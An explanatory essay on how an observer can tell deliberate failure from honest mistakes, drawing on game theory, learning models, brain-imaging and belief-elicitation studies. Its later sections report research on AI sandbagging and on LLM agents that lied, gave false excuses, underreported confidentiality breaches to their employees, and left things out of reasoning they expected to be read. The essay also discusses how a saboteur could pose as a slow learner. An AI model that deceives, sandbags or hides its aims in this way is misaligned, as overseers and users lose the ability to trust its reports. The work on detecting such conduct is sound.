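This expectation relies on a difference between beliefs and aims that philosophers call direction of fit. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the example that made the idea popular, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If what he buys differs from the list, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective's record differs from what the man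 buys, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it should fit the facts, while a desire is like the list because the person acts to make the facts fit it.

The philosopher Michael Smith turned this into a causal claim. Roughly, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when it appears false to the person, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and make the person try to bring it about. On this account, M's view of its partner should fade as the partner keeps playing left, but its wish to match should survive every mismatch. D's wish to mismatch should also survive, but D has nothing to correct.

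Sobel and Copp object that a perception has this effect only if the person trusts it. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could say instead that a belief disappears when the person comes to believe the opposite, but he would then be using the idea of belief to explain what a belief is. Requiring that the person count the perception as evidence leads to the same problem, since counting something as evidence is also a belief.

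Sobel and Copp also give examples of a belief and a desire that don't fit Smith's test. Fred is sure it won't rain and stays sure as black clouds approach, though he admits it looks like rain. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start losing. By Smith's test, Fred's belief looks like a desire and Sue's desire looks like a belief. Sobel and Copp conclude that beliefs and desires probably differ in many ways, and that no single test of this kind separates them.

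One reply is that direction of fit concerns how these states ought to respond to evidence, not how they do. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a view of this kind. On this view, Fred has a belief that he ought to give up. Sobel and Copp had already objected that a state has to meet the standards for beliefs only if it is a belief, so those standards can't be what makes it one. The reply also gives an observer little help. If M never learns, the observer has to establish that M has a false belief rather than a hidden aim before criticising it for ignoring the evidence.

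Despite these objections, the rule of thumb is still useful, because most beliefs respond to evidence that the person trusts. But to use it, the observer has to assume that the agent trusts what it sees, which is another assumption about the agent's beliefs.

### Which way an estimate moves

Armstrong's suggestion about Alice's poker program uses the same idea. Her second estimate, h₂, could stand for her own chance of winning or for Bob's. Suppose Bob looks confident, h₂ is 0.2, and he then turns over a weak hand. The next time Bob looks like that, Alice should raise h₂ if it is her own chance of winning and lower it if it is Bob's. After a few such hands, the observer can choose the meaning under which Alice's changes make h₂ more accurate.

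This is more informative than a fixed number, but it works only if Alice learns in the right direction. If she might learn in the wrong direction, each change fits the other name equally well.

### Nine lefts in a row

In the matching game, we can give M a simple way to learn. It starts as if it had already seen the partner play left once and right nine times, which statisticians call a Beta(1,9) prior. After each round it adds the new move to its count. M can always work out this move, because it knows its own choice and whether the two matched. After *l* lefts and *r* rights, its estimate of the partner's share of left moves is

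(1 + *l*) / (10 + *l* + *r*).

The estimate begins at 1/10. After eight lefts in a row it is 9/18, or one half, and M is indifferent between the two sides. After nine it is 10/19, or about 0.53, and M switches to left. This partner plays nine lefts in a row at the start only about 39% of the time, but M switches as soon as lefts outnumber rights by nine, which takes about 11 rounds on average.

D can learn in the same way from the opposite starting point, nine lefts and one right. Each left makes it more confident that right is the way to mismatch. It would switch to left only if rights outnumbered lefts by nine. The chance of this ever happening is (1/9)⁹, or about one in 400 million, so in practice D never switches.

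The misinformed saboteur, who wants to mismatch but shares M's false belief, also learns. It starts by playing left, which matches 90% of the time, then discovers its mistake and drops to 10%. Learning therefore removes one of the two differences that together made M and D look alike. Once every agent has an accurate view of the partner, only the agents that want to match do so most of the time.

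A failure to improve is harder to interpret. The agent with the stuck left button doesn't improve, and neither does the one that finds left too much effort. An observer can learn more by having the partner change its habits. Suppose it plays left 90% of the time for 20 rounds, with exactly 18 lefts, and then starts playing right 90% of the time:

| Agent | At the start | By round 20 | Just after the change | Once the agent has adjusted |
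|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Stuck button | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Low effort | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

M takes about 11 rounds to notice the change. D takes about 31, because the first 20 rounds strengthened a belief that was already right. Until it notices, D is accidentally a good teammate. Then it goes back to failing, while the other two keep succeeding. An agent that gives up a winning move just as the evidence for it becomes clear is probably not trying to win.

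### Slow learners

M learned quickly because its starting belief was weak. Suppose it had started as if it had seen ten lefts and 90 rights. Its first estimate would still be 0.1, but new lefts would have to outnumber new rights by 81 before it switched, which would take about 101 rounds. If it had started with 100 lefts and 900 rights, switching would take about 1,001 rounds. Such an agent could still be rational, since it may have played a thousand rounds with an earlier partner who favoured right and expect this one to be similar.

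To give the agent a fair chance to learn, an observer therefore has to guess how firmly honest players hold their mistaken beliefs. Suppose M is initially nine times as likely as D. Half of all Ms hold the weak belief, 45% hold the one that takes about 101 rounds to overcome, and 5% are too stubborn to change within 200 rounds. If after 40 rounds the agent is still playing right, nearly all Ms with the weak belief would have switched, so the odds of M to D fall from 9 : 1 to 4.5 : 1 and the probability of D rises from 10% to 18%. After 200 rounds only the stubborn Ms remain, so the odds are 0.45 : 1 and the probability of D is about 69%. If the observer had assumed that nobody is that stubborn, the same 200 rounds would have made D look almost certain.

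The observer could also look for learning that hasn't yet changed the agent's play. Ramsey's method, described earlier, offers the agent a lottery in place of its turn. An M that starts with ten lefts and 90 rights will at first accept only a lottery with more than a 90% chance of a match. After 20 straight lefts, its estimate of the chance of left has risen to 30/120, or 25%, so it should accept any lottery above 75%, even though it still plays right. D wants to avoid a match, so it would become less willing to risk one in the lottery as it grows surer that playing right will produce a mismatch.

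### Learning backwards

Alice's learning in Codenames is a harder case, because new data makes her model of Bob's associations less accurate. A version of M could have the same fault and count every left as a right. After nine straight lefts, its estimate of the probability of left would have fallen from 0.1 to 1/19, or about 0.05, which would favor playing right even more strongly.

As before, the number stored in the agent's program has two possible meanings. If it is the partner's share of left moves, the agent wants to match and learns backwards. If it is the share of right moves, the agent wants to mismatch and learns correctly. So the learning rule is one more thing that might be reversed. Changing the partner's habits wouldn't help the observer tell which meaning is right, because the backwards learner would follow D's row in the table.

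Alice's errors are suspiciously consistent. A learning rule that was merely poor would sometimes move her map towards Bob's by luck. To move it away every time, the rule has to depend on Bob's actual associations, much as a test-taker has to recognise the right answers to score far below chance.

But a single fault can have this effect. If a programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus, the rule would use good information in the wrong direction every time. To check for this, the observer could give the agent something to learn that doesn't involve its partner, such as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with a prize for each correct guess. If the agent drifts towards tails, its learning is probably at fault. If it soon settles on heads, the reversal is specific to the partner, and it becomes more likely that the agent wants to fail. The observer could also remove the need for learning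 by showing the agent its partner's move before it chooses. An M whose only fault is in its learning would then copy the move.

### Pretending to learn slowly

D could also pass for a slow learner. An honest player who needs about 101 rounds to change its mind plays right until then, and so does D. D therefore loses nothing by pretending until the switch is due, and if the two play together for only 80 rounds, D never has to switch. To pass for a quick learner, however, D would have to start playing left after about 11 rounds and would then lose 0.8 a round.

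The observer can make slow learning harder to fake by giving the agent evidence sooner. Suppose the agent sees a record of 1,000 of the partner's earlier moves, 900 of them left. An M that began with ten lefts and 90 rights would put the partner's share of left moves at 910/1,100, or about 83%, and would switch at once. D must either switch as well or claim not to believe the record. But some honest players won't believe it, particularly if the observer would gain from changing their minds.

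Developers can show an AI system evidence, but they can also train it further on the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that this training brought every model that was holding back up to full performance, but sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not holding back. Training can therefore end a failure without showing whether it was deliberate.

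### Mistakes that never meet the evidence

In all these cases, the agent could see its partner's moves. An agent can also act in a way that keeps it from ever finding out it is wrong. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) studied this possibility in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium of a game, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they may be wrong about what someone would do in a situation that never comes up. Since nothing that happens contradicts these beliefs, the players can repeat the game forever without discovering the mistake.

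In the matching game, M's own results contradict its belief, so it is not in this position. A small change to the game can put it there. Suppose in each round an agent can work on a task alone, with a 30% chance of success, or ask its partner for help. The task always succeeds if the partner helps and always fails if the partner refuses. The partner wants the task to succeed and would help every time. The agent also wants success, but thinks the partner has only a 10% chance of helping. It therefore expects a 10% chance of success from asking and a 30% chance from working alone, so it works alone.

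Everything the agent sees is consistent with its beliefs. It expected to succeed in three rounds out of ten, and it does. It never asks for help, so the partner never gets the chance to help or refuse. This pattern of play is self-confirming, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player must do what is best given what the others would really do, so the agent would have to ask for help.

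A saboteur would behave the same way. It knows that the partner would always help, so it works alone to keep the success rate at 30% instead of 100%. Neither agent will ever improve, however fast it learns. An observer who took the lack of improvement as a sign of bad intent would be wrong about the first agent, which has had no evidence to learn from.

Only some false beliefs lead people to do things that expose the error, as Fudenberg and Levine point out in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* with an example from economic policy. A government that is wrong about how people would react to a new policy may adopt the policy, and the results will then show that it was wrong. Other false beliefs keep people from trying the thing that would expose them. M's belief in the matching game is like the government's, since it leads M to do exactly what will prove it wrong. The agent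 that never asks for help has the other kind of false belief.

To correct its belief, the agent has to try something that looks like a bad idea. If its belief is as strong as if it had seen one offer of help and nine refusals, three offers in a row would raise its estimate from 1/10 to 4/13, or about 31%, just enough to make asking worthwhile. But the agent would expect the first request to reduce its successes by 0.2 on average. An agent that thinks many rounds ahead may accept that loss to find out whether it would get help, while one that considers only the current round never will.

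An observer can get round this by supplying the missing experience, for example by having the partner help three times without being asked. The honest agent should then start asking for help, while the saboteur, having learned nothing new, should go back to working alone. The saboteur could hide its aim by asking too, but it would then cause 0.7 fewer failures per round on average, which is what the team wants.

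### Watching the errors in a brain

An agent's play shows learning only when its estimate crosses the point at which it changes its mind. A brain scan might show the corrections as they happen. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer on the methods involved, explains that many models of learning are built around the prediction error, which is the gap between what someone expected and what happened. After each result,

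new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error.

A player in the matching game can be wrong about its partner's move or its own payoff. Suppose the partner plays left and the agent plays right, so the team fails. The long-shot player in the table below, introduced in the discussion of bets, knows the partner's habits but values a match on right at 9.

| Agent | Expected chance of left | Error about the partner | Expected payoff | Actual payoff | Error about the payoff |
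|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.1 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| D | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Long-shot player | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The three agents make the same move and get the same result, but each has a different pair of errors. An observer who could measure both errors in a person would know whether the failure was a mistake, the intended result or a lost gamble.

Several studies have looked for the two kinds of error using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Alan Hampton, Peter Bossaerts and John O'Doherty published one of them as *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (2008). An earlier version appears in Hampton (2007), in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain*, with details of the game. One player, the employer, chose whether to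 inspect, and the other, the employee, chose whether to work or shirk. The payoffs in cents, with the employer's first, were:

| | Employer doesn't inspect | Employer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |
| Employee shirks | 0, 50 | 25, 0 |

Sixteen pairs played, with one member of each pair in the scanner. The researchers compared three accounts of how people chose. The simplest is that players repeat whatever has recently been rewarded. The second is that they track what the opponent tends to do and respond to it. The third is that they also consider how their own choices will change the opponent's behaviour. For example, after inspecting often, an employer expects more work and can stop inspecting. The third account fitted the players' choices best.

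This account also fitted their brain activity best. When people chose, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with the expected payoff calculated from the account. After each result, activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, followed the correction for their influence on the opponent, while activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, followed the error in the expected payoff. Learning about an opponent and learning about rewards therefore seemed to involve partly different areas.

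In *Associative learning of social value*, Behrens, Hunt and colleagues (2008) asked people to choose between blue and green to win a reward, with advice from someone secretly working with the experimenters. To separate the two kinds of learning, the researchers varied the rewards and the reliability of the advice independently, so people had to learn about both. Two neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, handled the two kinds of learning in similar ways, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combined the results when people decided.

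People in this task could do well without knowing why the advice was bad. If an adviser is wrong nine times out of ten, it is best to do the opposite of what he says, whether he is lying or confused. So someone can learn to predict another person very accurately and still not know whether that person is an M or a D.

In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions* (Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2012), participants predicted the choices of another person who was learning which options gave rewards. An abstract for Caltech's *Behavioral Social Neuroscience Seminar* describes two signals. One, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was an error about the other person's reward, which participants seemed to work out by imagining themselves in that person's place. The other was an error about what the person chose.

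The second signal matters most when the other person wants something different from what the observer wants. Hiroyuki Nakahara, one of the researchers, made this point in a press release from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where the team worked. Suppose an observer watches D and imagines trying to match in its place. After each loss, the observer expects D to try left, but D plays right again. The repeated prediction errors show that the observer has misunderstood D, but they don't show whether D wants to lose or is just a slow learner.

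None of these studies could identify one person's aim. Hampton and his colleagues calculated each player's expected payoff from the money on offer, so they assumed that everyone was trying to win it. They also dropped one pair because of evidence that the two had colluded. Players can earn more by colluding. If the employee always works and the employer never inspects, the employer gets 100 cents a round and the employee gets nothing. The players swapped roles between sessions, so two who took turns at this would average 50 cents a round each, compared with about 22 in the game's Nash equilibrium. The employee in such a pair loses every round on purpose, but the researchers' model would treat each loss as a disappointment or a failure to learn.

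The main results are also averages over 15 people. An area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex could still reason about an opponent's reasoning in strategic games.

*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* comes closer to reading individuals. Most participants adapted when their opponent became more or less sophisticated. The researchers could predict from a person's brain activity how much that person would revise their beliefs about the opponent's sophistication, even if they had not used that person's data to build the prediction. A similar measure might one day show that a losing player was revising its view of its partner. But D revises its view too,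 especially if the partner changes its habits.

To look for the aim itself, researchers could calculate the payoff errors twice, once as if the player wanted to match and once to mismatch, and see which set fitted the brain scans better. They would first need to know how that player's brain responds to getting more or less than expected. They could learn this by scanning the player in a game where the aim seems obvious, such as winning cash in a lottery, but that assumes the player wants the cash.

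## Can the agent's own account settle it?

Asking players what they expect is faster than scanning their brains. If an agent plays right and every match is worth the same to it, an observer can infer its aim from its expectations. It wants to match if it thinks the partner plays left 10% of the time, and to mismatch if it thinks the partner plays left 90% of the time. This inference works only if the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs and reports them truthfully.

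### Fairness or fear of rejection?

Economists usually infer what people want from their choices by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that this is often implausible, because ordinary people find it as hard as economists do to learn the true odds. A wrong assumption about expectations can lead a researcher to misjudge people's aims. Suppose students ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their pay. A researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about pay. Manski proposes asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with their choices.

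He illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which many experimenters took as a sign that they care about fairness. But a selfish proposer who fears a refusal may do the same. Manski considers selfish proposers, who want as much money as possible, and fair ones, who want the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large as possible. Their best offers depend on how they expect the responder to react:

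| Expected chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from $0 to $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

A selfish proposer with the expectations in the top row thinks an offer of $2.50 has a 75% chance of being accepted. That makes it worth 0.75 × $7.50, or about $5.63, which is better than the $5 from an even split. A selfish proposer with the expectations in the middle row thinks the same offer has only a one in three chance, which makes it worth $2.50, and so offers $5. If responders actually behave as in the top row, the proposer who offers $5 has an exaggerated fear of rejection, which costs about 63 cents a game on average.

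Four of the six proposers offer $5. Suppose we ask each of them how likely the responder would be to accept $2.50. One who says 75% must be fair, because a selfish proposer with that expectation would have offered less. One who says 25% must be selfish. But one who says 33% could be either, so knowing a proposer's expectations doesn't always reveal their aim. Taking away the responder's right to refuse would show which they are, because a selfish proposer would then offer nothing and a fair one would still offer half.

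Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, used the remedy with a large representative sample of Dutch people. They estimated how much people dislike unequal outcomes by combining choices in the ultimatum game with the chances proposers gave of their offers being accepted.

### Paying for honest answers

People may answer carelessly if nothing depends on what they say. Economists therefore often pay them using a scoring rule, a formula that calculates the payment from the probability a person stated and the actual result. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) traces the most common scoring rule to a 1950 proposal for getting honest opinions from weather forecasters.

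In the matching game, suppose a player says that the partner will play left with probability *r*. The player earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² points if the partner plays left and 1 − *r*² if the partner plays right. If the player really thinks that the probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term, a penalty, depends on the player's answer. It is zero when *r* equals *p*, so the player does best by answering honestly.

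M says 10% and expects 0.91 points. D would also expect 0.91 points from an honest answer of 90%, but only 0.27 if it said 10% to pass for M. Lying therefore loses D 0.64 points on average, which may be a small loss to it. Suppose an honest answer would lead the team to replace D with a loyal, well-informed player for the next 20 rounds. The team would then expect 0.8 fewer failures per round, or 16 fewer in all. D would answer honestly only if it valued each point more than 25 failures.

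Scoring rules have other weaknesses. A cautious player can reduce the risk of a very low score by giving an answer closer to 50%. Experimenters can avoid this by letting points count as chances of winning a fixed prize. A player may also use the prediction as insurance. M, for example, wins the round if the partner plays right, so it might overstate the chance of left to earn something either way. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment in which 32.5% of choices fitted this kind of hedging when players earned money from both the game and their predictions, compared with about 15% when they earned money from only one. The same researchers found no sign of hedging in another game.

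The evidence on whether payment makes answers more accurate is mixed. In one of the experiments that Schotter and Trevino review, people who got a flat fee predicted as well as those paid by a scoring rule. This is reassuring for surveys of people who have no reason to lie, but it doesn't apply to D.

### When people don't act on what they say

Even honest people often act against their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 different games once each, with three options per player, and say what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half of the games, players didn't choose the option that would have paid best if their stated beliefs were right. Someone choosing at random would have picked the best-paying option a third of the time.

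Most other studies have found more consistency. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) reports that 67.2% of choices fitted the player's stated beliefs. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists results from 57% to 89% for games with two options, where random choice would give 50%.

These figures assume that everyone wants the money. A fair proposer who thinks $2.50 has a 75% chance of acceptance but offers $5 would count as inconsistent, even though the offer suits the proposer's aim. D would look inconsistent for the same reason if it honestly said that its partner usually plays left and then played right. A mismatch between words and actions can therefore be a sign of deliberate failure, but a weak one, because loyal players often show the same mismatch. Suppose that 10% of the players who say "90% left"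 are saboteurs who always play right, and that the loyal ones play right 20% of the time. If one of these players chooses right once, the probability of sabotage rises from 10% to 36%. After five times in a row, it is above 99% if loyal players' lapses are independent, but lower if some of them have misunderstood the game.

Such a mismatch can have several innocent explanations. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their play. In the working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, they suggest that people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting a move than when choosing their own. Asking M about its partner could therefore lead M to form a better belief than the one it had been acting on, which would make M look like D.

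Wolff and Folli think people are often unsure what they believe. They imagine someone who bets on a football team after putting its chances of winning at 60%, then remembers on the way home that a top scorer is injured and lowers the estimate to 33%. In their model, a person draws an estimate from a range of possible ones each time they need one, so the estimate behind a choice can differ from the one they later report.

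They developed this model after an experiment in which 55 people chose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. Players won €7 if they chose a different box from the one chosen by a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment, so they openly had D's aim of mismatching. Only about 68% of their choices fitted the beliefs they stated afterwards. Seeing more of the earlier participants' choices didn't raise this figure, although Wolff and Folli had expected it to. They suggest that new information makes people less sure at first if it contradicts what they already thought. To test the model, they ran another experiment in which they asked for the same beliefs again seven seconds later. People often gave different numbers, though they had learned nothing new. An observer could also ask twice. If a player gives nearly the same answer both times and then makes a choice that doesn't fit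 it, uncertainty is a less likely explanation.

Players can also act against their beliefs to teach an opponent. Schotter and Trevino describe repeated games in which some players knowingly passed up a higher payoff in the early rounds and kept choosing the move that would lead to a stable outcome. They did this to succeed later, and once their opponents caught on, both players settled into that outcome.

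### Surprise, regret and candour

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong proposes looking at two kinds of behaviour that may reveal more than an ordinary answer. One is surprise or regret, which suggests that events have differed from what someone expected. The other is what people say when they are likely to be honest, and he would give these statements extra weight. For example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be honest than a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office.

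An agent's surprise is mainly evidence of what it believed, and its regret is mainly evidence of what it wanted. This distinction is much like the one between the two kinds of prediction error in the brain studies. Over 20 rounds, M should be surprised about 18 times and D about twice. In the poker game, if Alice calls, wins and then looks dismayed, she probably wanted to lose.

People can fake or hide these reactions, though, and poker players practise doing so. Armstrong also points out that we would use introspection and our own models of people to decide what counts as regret and when people are likely to be honest. This may work badly for an agent unlike us.

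He doubts that asking Alice would settle the matter. If she wants Bob, admitting it could ruin her chances with him. If she wants the money, she has reason not to reveal how she reads a poker hand. She might even tell the truth, hoping nobody will believe her. A commenter added that she may not know what she wants, and that if she ends up with Bob, she may decide she had wanted him all along.

An agent that fails on purpose has a strong reason to claim that it made a mistake, because a team will usually give a mistaken player more information and another chance but may remove a saboteur. The claim is also hard to disprove, because D's moves are the ones that M would make. Suppose 80% of Ms and 95% of Ds say, when challenged, that they misjudged the partner. If the observer initially put the probability of D at 10%, this answer raises it only to about 12%. A confession would be much more informative.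 If 0.1% of Ms would falsely confess to sabotage and 5% of Ds would truthfully confess, a confession raises the probability of D from 10% to about 85%.

The observer can check some claims of a mistake by watching what the agent does next. An M that understands its mistake should switch to left. If D says it realises the partner favours left, it must also switch or give itself away. A more careful D would say that it still expects the partner to play right and has been unlucky. The observer can then offer a bet that the partner will play right next, which an M with that expectation would gladly take and D would expect to lose.

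### AI agents that write out their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer can read more than their answers. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied this reasoning in a simulated company where AI agents act for employees. Two data scientists have to divide two projects. Both are much better prepared for one of the projects, but it involves working with an engineer whom both privately refuse to work with because of repeated harassment. Their agents have read about all this in private messages and have instructions to keep such matters confidential, but a product manager's agent keeps asking them for concrete reasons.

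The main experiment included 140 data scientists' agents, running on seven models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Of these, 135 tried to get the project without the engineer. Forty-one made false claims, such as that their employee was well suited to it, and another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false before they made it, though a colleague who noticed the error might think that the agent had misjudged its employee's skills. The other 21 had read the fact that contradicted their claim, but their reasoning didn't show that they knew the claim was false. They may have overlooked the fact or taken it into account without writing it down.

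Eighteen of the 20 agents argued their doubts away before sending the message, and 12 of these ended up treating the false claim as true. One agent first recognised that calling its employee strong for the project would contradict her own assessment, but later concluded that "it's not a lie". Someone who read only the end of its reasoning would think the agent was sincerely mistaken.

In another experiment, a colleague asked one data scientist for help at 4 p.m., the only hour the engineer was free for a first meeting. In 28 of 70 runs, the data scientist's agent gave this clash as its reason for not joining the engineer's project. Taraz and colleagues examined the agent's reasoning in 14 runs where it presented the hour as fixed. In all 14, the agent had named avoiding the engineer as its real reason and decided to give the clash instead.

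They also ran a version in which this data scientist didn't want to avoid the engineer. Her agent then asked the colleague to move the meeting, or turned down the 4 p.m. slot, in 58 of 62 runs. This supports what the agents had written, and is also evidence about models whose reasoning the researchers couldn't read. One such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the excuse in eight of ten runs, but readily moved the meeting when it had no reason to avoid the engineer.

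### How the agents judged each other

The agents also had to judge whether their colleagues' reasons were genuine. Taraz and colleagues used another language model to look for signs of doubt in 82 runs with strict confidentiality instructions. The model read the reasoning, private notes and messages of all five agents in each run, including those acting for the engineer, the product manager and the data scientists' manager. It found 187 occasions, across 60 of the runs, when an agent suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful.

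One common trigger was an obstacle that the other agent could easily have worked around, such as a clash with a single proposed meeting time. This makes sense because someone who wanted to join a project would normally suggest another time. In 62 of the 82 runs, one data scientist's agent also considered whether the other data scientist was avoiding the engineer, usually because its own employee was doing so. In one run of the main experiment, an agent that suspected this stopped pressing its colleague to take the project and offered to approach the manager together.

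The language model that counted the 187 doubts didn't check whether they were correct, so the count measures only how often agents distrusted one another. An agent that suspected everyone would have raised the count more than one that correctly identified a single false excuse. The runs also come from one invented workplace, with about ten for each model, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that their rates would hold elsewhere.

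### Does the reasoning show what drives the agent?

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, which is one reason why Taraz and colleagues define deception by what an agent does rather than what it intends. Another of their experiments shows how admissions can change when behaviour doesn't. They told 100 agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, and compared them with 100 agents that had the same confidentiality instructions but not this one:

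| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that made false claims | 30 | 28 |
| Of these, agents that first acknowledged the falsehood | 21 | 12 |

The instruction barely changed how many agents made false claims, but fewer of the agents that made them acknowledged in their reasoning that the claims were false. The numbers are small, and Taraz and colleagues treat the result cautiously. If it holds up, the absence of such an acknowledgment is only weak evidence that an agent believes what it says, especially if someone has told it to be honest.

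After each run, the employees asked their agents how things had gone. Taraz and colleagues read the records of 38 agents that had revealed private information. Most were candid with their employees about this, but about five understated what they had revealed. One assured its employee that it had protected her private reason, although it had noted in its reasoning that its wording arguably gave away her dislike. In a different run, an agent posted a claim, noticed just afterwards that it was false, kept it because it was useful, and admitted this only to its employee. These cases fit Armstrong's point about the setting, since an agent has less reason to hide a useful lie from the person it helps than a breach of confidence from the person it has let down.

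An agent that expects people to read its reasoning may also leave out what it wants to hide. Suppose a language model playing the matching game writes that its partner will probably play left, so it will choose right to avoid a match. This is strong evidence of deliberate failure, because a loyal player would have little reason to write it. If the model instead writes that its partner will probably play right, the observer learns less, because M would write this sincerely and a careful D could write it as cover.
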